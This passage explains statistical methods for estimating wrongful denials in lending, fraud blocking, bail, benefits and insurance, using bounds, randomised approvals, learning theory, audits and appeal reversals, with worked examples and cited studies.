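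An analyst can also set limits using a related outcome recorded for everyone, such as credit card default. Suppose card default and loan default match for 90% of approved applicants, and the analyst assumes they would match equally often for denied applicants. If 20% of denied applicants defaulted on a card, between 10% and 30% would have defaulted on the loan. When cases are assigned to reviewers at random, the analyst can instead calculate a range from each reviewer's decisions and keep only the values that all the ranges share.

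The researchers applied their method to 372,346 personal-loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third led to a loan. The rest included applicants who turned down the bank's offer, perhaps because another bank had made a better one, so the unrecorded information that affected which applications were funded was partly the applicants' and not only the bank's. If funded and unfunded applicants with the same features were equally likely to default, a score trained on funded loans had an AUC of 0.637. If unfunded applicants could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705.

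Such assumptions could also change who gets a loan. The researchers built a second score from the highest default rates possible if unfunded applicants were up to twice as likely to default. If the bank funded only the safest third of applicants, switching to this score would reverse its decision on 10.1% of all applications.

Some conclusions held even under fairly large departures from the usual assumption. The first score's mean squared error was 24% higher for applicants below the median income than for those above it. This gap could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same features. The AUC, however, was almost the same for both income groups, so the choice of measure mattered as much as the missing outcomes.

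The calculations build on the doubly robust formula, and Rambachan and colleagues also assume overlap. That assumption fails below a strict cut-off, where no similar cases were approved and the analyst has no failure rate to adjust. Assuming a limit on how quickly repayment changes with the score could help. In the credit-score example, if the repayment rate falls by 2 to 6 percentage points for every 20 points of score, it is between 83% and 87% just below the cut-off, but between 53% and 77% for scores of 500–519.

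### Finding a better rule without the missing outcomes

A regulator may care less about the number of wrongful denials than about whether the institution could have used a better rule. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies the *fairness-accuracy frontier*, which compares rules on three measures: accuracy for each of two groups, and fairness between them. A rule is on the frontier if every rule that does better on one measure does worse on another.

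They show that an auditor can test an existing rule without assuming why some outcomes are missing, when accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means similar approval rates. The auditor checks whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the rule on the frontier. If none would, the method constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

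As a simplified example, suppose an auditor tests a rule on old applications that loan officers decided. The rule would deny 500 renters and approve 500 homeowners. The officers approved 80% of each type, and 90% of the approved renters repaid, compared with 60% of the approved homeowners. The repayment rate for all 500 renters would be between 72%, if none of the renters the officers denied would have repaid, and 92%, if all of them would have. For the homeowners, the same calculation gives 48% to 68%. Approving the renters instead of the homeowners would keep the approval rate the same and produce at least 40 more correct decisions. If the same swap works in both groups, the existing rule isn't on the frontier.

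Without further assumptions, an auditor can usually bound the frontier but not locate it exactly. An existing rule that passes the test may still be a poor one, since passing means only that some possible set of missing outcomes would justify it. Liu, Molinari and Velez can locate the frontier exactly, for any measure of accuracy or fairness, but only if the files contain all the relevant information and overlap holds. A strict cut-off violates overlap, so the exact version cannot be used with one. They have not yet published an application to real data.

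### A randomised test of advice to judges

Randomisation can remove the need for some of these assumptions, even when the institution can't randomise the decisions themselves. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA scores defendants' risk from their age and criminal history, and a formula turned the scores into a recommendation to release the defendant without payment or to demand cash bail. Judges received the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases and always made the final decision.

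Nobody knows how the defendants given cash bail would have behaved if released without payment. But random assignment means that, apart from chance, the same share of both groups would have behaved well. If advice leads judges to release 20 more people who behave well, it must also lead them to impose unnecessary cash bail on 20 fewer. Here are invented results for two groups of 1,000 defendants:

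| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released without payment and behaved well | 600 | 620 |
| Unnecessary cash bail, if 700 of the 1,000 would behave well | 100 | 80 |
| Unnecessary cash bail, if 800 would | 200 | 180 |

The trial can't determine which of the last two rows is right, but the difference is 20 in both. This works only if the advice affects defendants through the judge's decision alone, so the judge must not tell them what the PSA recommended.

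In interim data on 1,891 first arrests, the advice did not significantly change the judges' error rate. The judges agreed with the PSA about 5.6 percentage points more often when they could see its recommendation. The wider research reviewed in *Man and machine* similarly suggests that AI advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate bounds on how its decisions would have compared with the judges' decisions. In the 943 cases decided without the PSA's advice, judges released 195 people for whom it recommended cash bail, and their behaviour after release was recorded. Judges also imposed cash bail on 89 people whom the PSA would have released, and it is unknown how they would have behaved if released.

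Suppose that 130 of the 195 behaved well. Following the PSA would have added 130 unnecessary cash bail decisions and avoided between 0 and 89 others, for a net increase of 41 to 130. The range is wide, but even its low end is an increase. The researchers' own bounds can be narrower because they also use the cases decided with advice.

The researchers found that the PSA alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did. Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 version of the study reports that the PSA's overall error rate was also significantly higher when the outcome was new violent crime. The judges did better if an unnecessary cash bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as much as a new violent crime. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which they could conclude that the PSA was better.

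This is compatible with the finding by Kleinberg and colleagues that a model ranked New York defendants better than judges did. Their simulation could set the model's cut-off to match the judges' release rate. The PSA's recommendations used a fixed cut-off and called for cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judges imposed it in 25%. Some of the PSA's extra errors may therefore come from the cut-off rather than poor ranking. But the added strictness did not significantly reduce the share of cases in which a defendant was released and then misbehaved.

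The researchers had Llama 3, an open-weight language model from 2024, decide the same cases. Its decisions were also harsher than the judges' and imposed more unnecessary cash bail. Llama 3 is far behind current models, and it received only the information used by the PSA, so this is weak evidence about what a newer model could do with a full case file.

The trial treats cash bail as the denial, but some defendants paid and went home, while others granted release without payment stayed in jail because another authority wanted them held. Its counts of unnecessary cash bail therefore do not measure unnecessary detention.

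### Whether wide ranges are useful

The objection to wide bounds is practical. A manager who hears that her institution made between 0 and 3,000 wrongful denials can't tell whether to change the rule. An estimate of 1,800 at least gives her something to act on, even if it is based on a doubtful assumption.

Bounds are useful because a single number doesn't show the assumption it depends on. Someone who reads "1,800 wrongful denials" can't tell that the figure would be 1,000 if reviewers had good reasons that they didn't record. Rambachan and colleagues recommend that researchers report bounds, with limits justified by knowledge of the setting. The 1,000–1,800 range is consistent with this advice, but it is only as credible as the claim that Γ is between 1 and 3.

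Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, offer a way to avoid some bounds by restricting what the analyst tries to measure. For example, a judge may be able to release a defendant, order supervision or order detention. A penalty for supervising someone who would have behaved well without supervision depends on one unobserved outcome. An extra penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime, but would not have done so under supervision, depends on two outcomes for the same person that nobody can observe together.

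Koch and Imai prove that data can determine the average penalty exactly only if the penalty is a sum of separate scores for each potential outcome, as the first one is. Using such a penalty removes one source of uncertainty but leaves out harms that a judge may care about. It doesn't solve the problem of unrecorded information, because their proof assumes that there is none. The proof also assumes that overlap holds.

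A wide range matters less when the institution is comparing two rules. In the earlier example of raising a cut-off, the original rule made between 0 and 3,000 wrongful denials and the strictest one between 1,750 and 4,750. Although these ranges overlap, the strictest rule always makes exactly 1,750 more wrongful denials, because the unknown outcomes of the original 3,000 denied applicants affect both totals equally and cancel out. The judges' trial relies on a similar cancellation. An analyst should therefore calculate the range of the difference rather than compare the two ranges.

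For a single rule, the range matters only if different values within it would lead to different decisions. Suppose a programme to re-examine denials is worth its cost when more than 500 of them are wrongful. A range of 1,000 to 1,800 wrongful denials is then enough to justify the programme. If the range is 0 to 3,000, the institution needs more evidence, such as successful appeals, which can raise the lower limit.

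When an institution has to decide before it can get that evidence, it can compare the worst result of each decision. Suppose between 15% and 35% of a group of applicants would default, and a bad loan costs three times what a good one earns. In the worst case, a 35% default rate, the lender loses on average 0.4 times the earnings on a good loan per approval. If it treats a denial as costing nothing, it denies the whole group.

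Suppose a regulator values the harm of denying a good applicant at twice the earnings on a good loan. If only 15% of the group would default, the average harm per denial is 1.7 times those earnings, so the worst case from approving the group is less bad than the worst case from denying it. A lender that assigns no harm to denial considers only the highest possible default rate, so it will tend to deny more applicants when it knows less about them.

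## Approving a random share of cases that would be denied

An institution can gather the missing evidence by approving a small random share of the cases its rule would deny and recording how they turn out. The methods described so far rely instead on past decisions that happened to vary, or on assumptions about people who were denied. Random approval works even when a single automated threshold decides every case. Because the selection is random, information left out of the files can't bias it.

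### A lottery among blocked payments

Suppose a payments company blocks 100,000 payments as likely fraud.

1. The software scores each payment as usual and marks the risky ones for blocking.
2. It releases each marked payment with a known chance, here 1%.
3. It logs the score, the chance of release, the original decision and the final one.
4. The company waits for the outcomes, which can take two months because cardholders are slow to dispute charges.
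5. It gives each released payment a weight of 1 divided by its chance of release, and adds up the weights of the legitimate ones.

If the company releases 1,000 payments and 700 prove legitimate, each of the 700 counts as 100 payments, so about 70,000 of the blocked payments were legitimate. The 95% range is roughly 67,200 to 72,800. This is inverse-probability weighting, except that the company sets each payment's chance of release and so doesn't have to estimate it.

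The width of the range depends on how many cases the company releases and hardly at all on their share of all denials, so a large institution can learn a lot by releasing a tiny share. By Mansouri's count, the online lender LendingClub rejected 337,277 applications in 2012 and issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted. Approving 1,000 of the rejected applications at random (0.3%) would have let LendingClub estimate the repayment rate among all of them to within about 3 percentage points. If half of those 1,000 loans had defaulted, LendingClub's defaults would have risen by about 6%.

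The share of blocked payments that are legitimate is harder to estimate for small groups. If 2,000 of the blocked payments came from one country, the company would release about 20 of them. If 14 of those were legitimate, the 95% range for the legitimate share would be 48% to 85%. Raising the chance of release to 20% for payments from that country would give about 400 releases and a margin of about 4 points.

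Rare harms are even harder to detect. Suppose one blocked payment in 5,000 would cost somebody their life savings. A sample of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing no such payment. If it contains none, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%, so as many as 300 of the 100,000 blocked payments could still be that harmful.

The estimate also depends on the company blocking the other 99%. If it stopped blocking payments entirely, fraudsters would probably send more of them, and the share of legitimate payments would fall.

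### Releasing fewer of the riskiest cases

A company can cut the cost by giving riskier payments a smaller chance of release. Suppose 60,000 of the blocked payments score just above the cut-off and 90% of them are legitimate, while the other 40,000 score much higher and only 40% are legitimate. The table compares two ways of releasing 1,000 payments.

| | Same chance for all | Chance varies with risk |
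|---|---|---|
| Released near the cut-off | 600 (1%) | 900 (1.5%) |
| Released among the high scores | 400 (1%) | 100 (0.25%) |
| Fraudulent payments let through | 300 | 150 |
| Margin of error, legitimate payments near the cut-off | ±1,400 | ±1,200 |
| Margin of error, legitimate payments among the high scores | ±1,900 | ±3,800 |
| Margin of error, total | ±2,400 | ±4,000 |

Varying the chance of approval halves the fraud but makes the estimated total of wrongful blocks less certain. That is a good trade for a company deciding whether to move its cut-off, since the move would affect the payments near it, but a poor one for a regulator who wants to know the total.

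Stripe, which processes online card payments, has used this approach. The company blocks high-risk payments by default, according to its *Transaction risk prevention*. A Stripe talk at PyData, a programming conference, explained that a model trained only on payments that went through would "forget" how to detect the fraud that earlier models had blocked. Michael Manapat, then a manager at the company, described Stripe's remedy in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk recorded in 2018.

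Manapat began by giving every payment the model would block the same 5% chance of release, so each released payment has a weight of 20. In his invented example, 100,000 of a million payments score above the cut-off. The company releases 5,000 of them and 4,000 prove fraudulent, so the model has caught about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds scored below the cut-off and went through, so the model's recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. The other 1,000 released payments were legitimate, which implies about 20,000 wrongful blocks, or about 2% of all legitimate payments.

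He then recommended lowering the chance of approval as the score rises, to perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 for the highest scores. A risk team might budget $10,000 a month for fraud that the company knowingly lets through, and he would spend most of it near the cut-off, where the model is least certain. The company can use the same log to test any number of new models or cut-offs, whereas an ordinary trial compares only two models.

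In Stripe's estimates of precision and recall, a payment released with a chance of one in 10,000 had a weight of 10,000, so the estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day period they covered. Setting a minimum chance of release would reduce the jumps but let through more fraud.

Insurers face the reverse problem, since they learn whether a claim is fraudulent only by investigating it. They typically investigate the most suspicious claims, and *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that this can teach them the wrong signs of fraud. It proposes choosing claims to investigate at random, with each claim's chance proportional to its predicted risk of fraud. Comparing such methods on real data would require claims that an insurer had already chosen at random and investigated.

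### Randomised loans in South Africa

Random approval can also measure how a denial affects the applicant. For *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) worked with a South African lender whose managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. The lender made four-month loans to low-income workers at an annual rate of 200%. The median loan in the experiment was $127, or 40% of the borrower's monthly income.

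In late 2004, loan officers at eight branches assessed about 3,000 first-time applicants and approved 1,405. They divided the rest into 705 "egregious" rejections, for reasons such as suspected fraud or very poor credit history, and 787 marginal ones. Software then chose some of the marginal applicants at random for the officers to approve, but none of the egregious ones. Marginal applicants with better credit scores had a 50% chance of selection and the others 25%. Applicants didn't know that the decision was partly random.

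The software selected 325 people, but only 53% of them received a loan, because the officers' pay depended partly on repayment and the branch manager made the final decision. Of the marginal applicants the software did not select, 2% received a loan. Karlan and Zinman therefore compared everyone selected with everyone not selected, whether or not they borrowed. If they had compared borrowers with non-borrowers, the officers' judgement about who was a good risk would have affected the results.

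Six to twelve months later, a survey firm that did not know about the experiment interviewed 626 of the 787 households. Selected applicants were 11 percentage points more likely to be in work, and their households were 5.8 points less likely to have gone hungry in the previous month. They were also 7.4 points more likely to be above the poverty line, though that result was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only about half of those selected borrowed, so the effects on borrowers were roughly twice as large. This calculation uses the same division as the comparison of lenient and strict loan officers, with the software's message as the instrument.

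The employment effect may have come from loans for transport or car repairs that helped people keep their jobs. There was some evidence of worse mental health, mainly more stress. Two years after the experiment, selected applicants were more likely to have a credit score, and their scores were no lower than other people's, which suggests that mounting debts at such an interest rate had not wiped out the benefits.

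The lender made 172 loans to selected applicants. Borrowers repaid 71.5% of these in full, compared with 76.4% of ordinary first loans. Karlan and Zinman estimate a profit of about $32 per marginal loan, which is less than on ordinary loans, but they call their profit figures speculative.

The share of wrongful denials is less clear than the repayment rate suggests, because the branches chose which of the selected applicants to approve. Of the 325 selected, about 123 repaid in full, and nobody knows whether the 153 who were refused again would have, so the share who would have repaid is between 38% and 85%. If the branches had followed every instruction, the lender would have had a single estimate with an ordinary margin of error.

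*Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* describes how Karlan and Zinman later used the method with a lender in Manila, which randomly accepted some marginal applications from small businesses.

### The cost of learning only from approvals

An institution can use a lottery to measure how well an existing rule works, but it may also want to improve the rule as cases arrive. It then has to decide how many bad approvals to accept in order to learn more. Theorists call this problem *apple tasting*. A learner examines apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner discovers only the first kind.

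Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, trace the problem to work by Helmbold and others in 2000, which showed how to adapt a method designed for complete feedback. Suppose that method would make at most M₊ bad approvals and M₋ wrongful denials before it learned the right rule. When it sees nothing after a denial, it can approve each case it would otherwise deny with a small chance q. Over T cases, this adds at most qT bad approvals. Each error that leads to wrongful denials now goes unnoticed until the lottery happens to approve such a case, which takes 1/q attempts on average, so these errors cost about M₋/q mistakes. The sum of the two costs is smallest when q = √(M₋/T), and the expected total is then at most

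M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

With M₊ = 20, M₋ = 4 and 10,000 cases, the learner should approve a random 2% of the cases it would otherwise deny. It would then make at most 420 mistakes, compared with 24 under complete feedback. With a million cases, the share it should approve falls to 0.2% and the limit rises to 4,020 mistakes, which is 0.4% of all cases, down from 4.2%. The result assumes that some rule available to the learner is right about every case, and it counts both kinds of mistake equally.

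The problem is harder when applicants who would repay are the exception. A lender that knows all but one type of applicant will repay can approve everybody and identify the bad type after one default. If it instead knows that all but one type will default, it may have to make many bad loans to find the good type. Raman and colleagues show that with unlimited types, the expected number of mistakes in this second situation grows with the square root of the number of cases.

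None of this strictly requires randomness. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that a learner that makes no random choices can also succeed, for any set of rules that is learnable in the easiest version of the problem with complete feedback. Choosing the order of cases can also help. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026), the learner sees all the cases at the start and decides which to try next, like a company choosing which job applicants to interview. For some sets of rules, the number of mistakes then grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases, a rate that doesn't occur when cases arrive in a fixed order.

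A rule that never approves anyone below its threshold can't benefit from these results. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) simulated a new bank that profits if at least 70% of its borrowers repay. The bank starts with a cut-off on real-world credit scores, gathers repayment data, trains a model and then lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 70%. Starting cut-offs of 650 or higher led to nearly useless rules, even with 10,000 simulated applicants, while more lenient ones could lead to nearly ideal rules.

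They also prove that some common learning methods never loosen an initial rule so strict that every approved borrower repays, because these methods change a rule only when it makes visible errors.

One solution is to give every kind of case some chance of approval, however small. A bank can still approve everyone it expects to repay and choose at random only among the others. Approving every hundredth case would also work in principle, but applicants might learn to time their applications.

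### When to stop testing

Kilbertus and colleagues don't count the losses from the test itself, but Wei (2020) does in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, for a simple case in which all applicants look alike and the lender gradually learns their repayment rate. Suppose a repaid loan earns 0.2 and a default costs 0.8, so the lender breaks even at a repayment rate of 80%. A new type of applicant repays either 95% or 50% of the time, and the lender considers these equally likely. Each loan loses 0.075 on average, so a strictly cautious lender would deny them all.

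But suppose that making 20 loans would be enough to learn which rate is right. Together, those loans would lose 1.5 on average. There is a 50% chance that the rate is 95%, in which case each later loan earns 0.15 on average. The test is therefore worth running if more than 20 such applicants will follow. With 200, the expected gain is 13.5 after subtracting the loss on the test loans.

Wei proves that if the lender values future profits less than present ones, the best policy is to be lenient at first and become stricter as outcomes accumulate. If the observed repayment rate falls too low, the lender stops approving and never resumes. An unlucky run of defaults might therefore lead it to deny a creditworthy group permanently. If the lender instead maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, with no preference for early profits, the best policy always keeps some chance of approval.

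A profit-seeking lender may therefore stop testing sooner than a regulator would like, especially since the calculation in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) gives a denial a value of zero. The paper also extends the method to applicants with different features and tests it on lending and criminal justice data.

Early leniency may be too expensive for a bank that can't afford a bad year. The method in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) limits the share of bad approvals in every round. It separates familiar kinds of case, which have enough recorded outcomes, from unfamiliar ones. It approves familiar cases with a model that meets a stricter limit than the overall one, which leaves room to approve some unfamiliar cases without exceeding the overall limit.

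Suppose at most 10% of all approvals may go badly, and the model keeps the rate among familiar cases to 5%. If it approves 900 familiar cases, at most 45 should go badly. The bank can then approve 50 unfamiliar cases, because even if all 50 fail, the total is 95 out of 950, or 10%. The full formula also leaves a small allowance for estimation error. As outcomes accumulate, unfamiliar kinds of case become familiar, and the model can decide them.

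On two standard datasets, one about income and one about credit, this method approved a larger share of the good cases in every group, with only a small drop in predictive performance. Its guarantee depends on starting with a rule that already meets the limit. The limit is on the number of failures, so a very large loss counts the same as a small one.

*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) looks at how an institution can test applicants with an intermediate action, which is cheaper than full approval but gives a less reliable indication of the outcome. For example, a lender might offer a small loan, though someone who repays $100 might not repay $5,000.

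### Whether random approval is fair and safe

A company that releases payments it believes to be fraudulent knows that some of them will do harm. In Manapat's invented example, releasing a flat 5% of the payments that would be blocked adds 4,000 frauds to the 10,000 that already get through. The usual defense is that every threshold above zero risk accepts some fraud, and that a company that never tests its rule may be harming far more legitimate customers. This defense is more persuasive when the company bears the fraud losses. In card fraud, Manapat explains, the shop that sold the goods usually bears the loss, so a payments company running such a test ought to consider reimbursing the shops.

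Random approval also means that two applicants with the same file can get different answers through no merit or fault of their own. This can already happen when one officer is lenient and another is strict. If the institution uses the lottery only to add approvals, everyone the ordinary rule would approve is still approved. The lender in Karlan and Zinman's study used random approval this way.

However, approval can harm an applicant, because a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than if the lender had refused. The South African applicants couldn't take into account that officers had first judged them a bad risk. An institution could disclose that it approves some applications at random without revealing which ones.

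The fairness objection is most serious in bail decisions, where the people at risk include possible victims who have no say. Kilbertus and colleagues consider it unethical to release defendants by coin flip. Limiting the lottery to defendants near the threshold makes it easier to justify, since many of them would be released or jailed depending on which judge was on duty.

Fraudsters can exploit random approvals by trying repeatedly. If each payment has a 1% chance of approval, someone who submits 100 payments has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Manapat advises making one decision for a whole payment session, so that a customer who retries a card gets the same answer each time. He recommends this because repeated attempts by one person aren't independent evidence, but it also makes retrying within a session pointless. A determined fraudster could still start new sessions with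 new cards, so the company would also need to limit the value of each payment it approves at random.

Some cases could cause harm too serious or permanent to risk for the sake of an estimate. The institution can exclude these cases by setting their chance of approval to zero, but it then learns nothing about them. Suppose the payments company excludes the riskiest 20,000 of its 100,000 blocked payments and estimates from a random sample of the other 80,000 that 70% are legitimate. That makes about 56,000 wrongful blocks, plus anywhere from 0 to 20,000 among the excluded payments, so the total is between 56,000 and 76,000, before allowing for sampling error. Releasing only payments near the threshold would leave a much wider range.

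### Denials that no lottery can test

The law forbids some random approvals. A New Hampshire judge who may not release murder defendants can't release a random 1% of them, and a benefits agency may have no power to pay people whom its rules exclude. Other random approvals would provide too little information or provide it too late. If a drug's harm takes twenty years to appear, a trial that begins today can't guide this decade's decisions.

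A lottery also covers only cases that arrive after it begins. A lender could offer loans to a random sample of the people it refused five years ago, but their finances will have changed, and some will be impossible to find. The lottery leaves out people who gave up while their case was on hold and people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

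## Re-examining denials through audits, appeals and test cases

A second reviewer can reopen a denied case and check whether the denial followed the rules. Unlike random approval, this review works on old denials and on cases that the law forbids approving. It can show whether a denial was improper, but not whether a rejected borrower would have repaid.

That limitation matters most where rules are used to predict an outcome, as in lending. It matters less in unemployment insurance, where anyone who meets the conditions set by law is entitled to the money. For such a programme, the improper denial rate is close to what an auditor most wants to know.

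### Sampling denied unemployment claims

US states have re-examined random samples of denied unemployment claims since August 2001, under a federal programme called Denied Claims Accuracy. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* explains the procedure.

1. Each week, the state draws a random sample of its new denials. Over a year it takes about 150 of each of three types.
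2. An investigator looks again at the reason for the denial, using the file and new information from the claimant, the employer and others.
3. The investigator records whether the denial was improper, what caused the error and who was responsible.
4. Analysts weight the results to represent all the state's denials.

A *monetary* denial means the claimant earned too little or worked too few hours in the period that counts. A *separation* denial concerns how the job ended, such as quitting without good cause. A *nonseparation* denial concerns ongoing requirements, such as being available for work and looking for it.

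The weights matter because the samples are the same size but come from groups of different sizes. Suppose a state issues 60,000 monetary, 10,000 separation and 30,000 nonseparation denials, and investigators find 15, 45 and 15 improper ones in the three samples of 150. The raw share is 75 out of 450, or 17%. Applying each sample's rate to its own group gives 12,000 improper denials out of 100,000, or 12%.

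Between 9% and 19% of all denials were improper over a ten-year period, according to O'Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, a brief from the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers. The national rate for monetary denials was 17.68% in 2020, 8.54% in 2022 and 11.26% in 2023. States issued an estimated 1.43 million monetary denials in the 2023 figures, so about 161,000 were improper. For the other two types, the rate has mostly stayed between 10% and 15% since 2011. (The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Performance Management* page lists a further set of rates, for 2024.)

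State figures vary much more. In Georgia, 34.81% of monetary denials were improper, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points because the sample had 146 cases. In California, 97.45% of monetary denials contained some error, but only 25.58% were improper. Most of California's errors involved the procedure for checking a claimant's more recent wages, and the claimant usually did not qualify anyway.

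A denial can be improper even if the state owed the claimant no money, because investigators check only the reason the state gave. If the state denied a man for quitting when he had been laid off, the denial is improper even if he had also earned too little to qualify. The department also publishes an adjusted rate, which leaves out improper denials that the agency or an appeal had already corrected. Neither rate measures how much money claimants lost, but O'Rourke cites a 1998 pilot study that put the loss at over 3% of all regular state benefits.

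The investigations may also miss some errors. In the 2024 samples, investigators did not interview the claimant in 41% to 56% of denied cases, depending on the type of denial, compared with 19% of paid cases. Some claimants who could have explained why they left their jobs may never have had the chance, so the true rate of improper denials could be higher than the published rate.

### Wrong decisions and faulty notices in food assistance

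The US food assistance programme, SNAP, has a similar check called the Case and Procedural Error Rate. It covers households whose benefits a state denied, suspended or ended. The US Department of Agriculture's page *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* gives the national rate for fiscal 2023 as 44.5%. That figure includes cases where the state sent an unclear letter or acted late, so it is not the share of denials that were wrong.

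| Problem found, fiscal 2023 | Share |
|---|---|
| The decision itself was inaccurate | 17% |
| The notice gave inaccurate information | 18% |
| The notice was unclear or not specific | 15% |
| The notice arrived late or never went out | 11% |
| The state acted too late | 13% |

One case can have several of these problems, so the shares add up to more than 44.5%. The 17% is the closest to an improper denial rate, and the headline 44.5% is 2.6 times as high. Faulty notices still matter because a household that can't tell why it lost its benefits will struggle to appeal.

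The overall rate rose from 23% in 2016 to 45% in 2023, but without a breakdown for each year, the increase doesn't show whether wrong decisions became more common. The rate for fiscal 2024 was 43.81%, and USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) lists state rates from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia. States' provisional figures for part of fiscal 2025 put the national rate at around 40%, according to the North Carolina Department of Health and Human Services' *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2025).

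The payment error rate gets more attention, but it covers only households that receive benefits. It combines overpayments and underpayments, and was 10.62% in fiscal 2025.

The financial consequences for states depend on their payment error rates. States at or above 6% will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of their benefit costs, in most cases from October 2027, and some may owe a separate penalty (USDA, 2026). Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state* counts 35 states that may have to pay in fiscal 2028. For errors in denials, USDA describes training, technical assistance and better data systems, but mentions no financial penalty.

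This gives states a reason to be cautious. Suppose a state pays $1 billion in benefits, $65 million of it in error, which is an error rate of 6.5%. It then demands more paperwork, and households receiving $40 million drop out. If $10 million of that was in error, the error rate falls to 5.7% ($55 million out of $960 million), and the state avoids a bill for 5% of its benefits, or $48 million. Households lose $30 million they were entitled to. Reviewers who sample the terminations might discover this, but their findings won't change the state's bill.

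### Successful appeals as a lower limit

Most institutions have no programme for sampling denials, but many hear appeals. Appeals alone aren't enough to estimate how many denials were improper, because people who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't. Suppose people appeal 100 of 1,000 denials and win 80. The total number of improper denials would be 800 if the same rate applied to the other 900, but only 80 if those 900 people didn't appeal because they knew they didn't qualify. It could also be somewhere in between.

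They do make it hard to claim that the number is below 80. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, turn this observation into a formal check on content moderation, where removing a post corresponds to denying a case. Let F be the number of removals that were wrong under the platform's own rules, and R the number that the platform reversed on appeal. If each reversal identifies a different wrong removal, the reversed removals are a subset of the wrong ones, so

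R ≤ F

The proof doesn't depend on who appeals, so the limit holds even if most people give up, though it is less useful then because R is small. It also holds before all the appeals are decided, because later reversals can only raise R.

The proof does depend on how the platform handles and counts its reversals:

- Every reversal must belong to the group of removals under study. A platform that compares March's removals with the reversals it made in March will count some posts that it removed in February.
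- The platform must count each removal only once, even if the user appealed twice.
- The second reviewer must use the same evidence, rules and standard of proof. A post that the platform restores because the user supplied new facts, or as a goodwill gesture, wasn't necessarily wrong to remove.
- The reversal must itself be correct.

The last two conditions will sometimes fail. If a share ε of reversals don't reveal a real error, the limit becomes

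F ≥ (1 − ε) × R

In the paper's example, a platform removes a million posts after promising that at most 3% of removals will be wrong. It later reverses 47,000 of them, or 4.7%. The promise allows 30,000 errors, which is 63.8% of the reversals, so the platform has broken its promise unless more than 36.2% of the reversals were unjustified. An auditor can therefore reach a conclusion without knowing ε exactly. If every reversal is justified, the auditor can detect the breach once about 64% of them have arrived.

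The result is theoretical, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test it on a platform's records. They cite European Commission figures showing that, over two years, users of online platforms in the EU contested about 165 million moderation decisions and the platforms reversed about 30% of them. But EU law doesn't require a platform to set an accuracy target in advance, so there may be no target to check against these numbers.

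A low number of reversals doesn't show that a platform's removals were correct. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, the share reversed on appeal will stay below a 3% target however bad the decisions are. A platform could also lower the number by rejecting more appeals.

Comparing reversals with the platform's own quality audit does not solve this problem either. Suppose the audit's 95% upper limit on wrong removals is 40,000, but the platform has reversed 47,000 removals. The limit and the reversals cannot both be right, so there must be a fault in the audit or the appeal records. But if quality got worse and the audit measured it correctly, the limit would rise too, and the comparison would not reveal the decline.

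### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Private insurers run the Medicare Advantage part of the US Medicare programme. In 2024 they fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for prior authorisation, or 7.7% of the total, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

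That makes about 380,000 reversals, or 9.3% of all denials. If each corrected an improper denial, at least 9.3% of denials were improper. But KFF notes that some of the original requests may have lacked required documents. When a doctor supplies them on appeal, the second reviewer sees new evidence, so the reversal doesn't show that the first decision broke the rules. If half the reversals were of this kind, the lower limit would fall to 4.6%.

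A random sample of denials gives a better estimate of how many were wrong than appeals do. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported on a sample of denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued during one week in June 2019. Of the prior authorisation denials in the sample, 13% were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. KFF's figures for 2019 show that patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, which implies that at least about 6% of denials were wrong. The sample's 13% is consistent with that minimum and far below the success rate on appeal.

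The newest figures are for 2025 and come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

| Large insurers, non-urgent requests, 2025 | Denied | Overturned, of those appealed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Marketplace plans | 18% | 43% |

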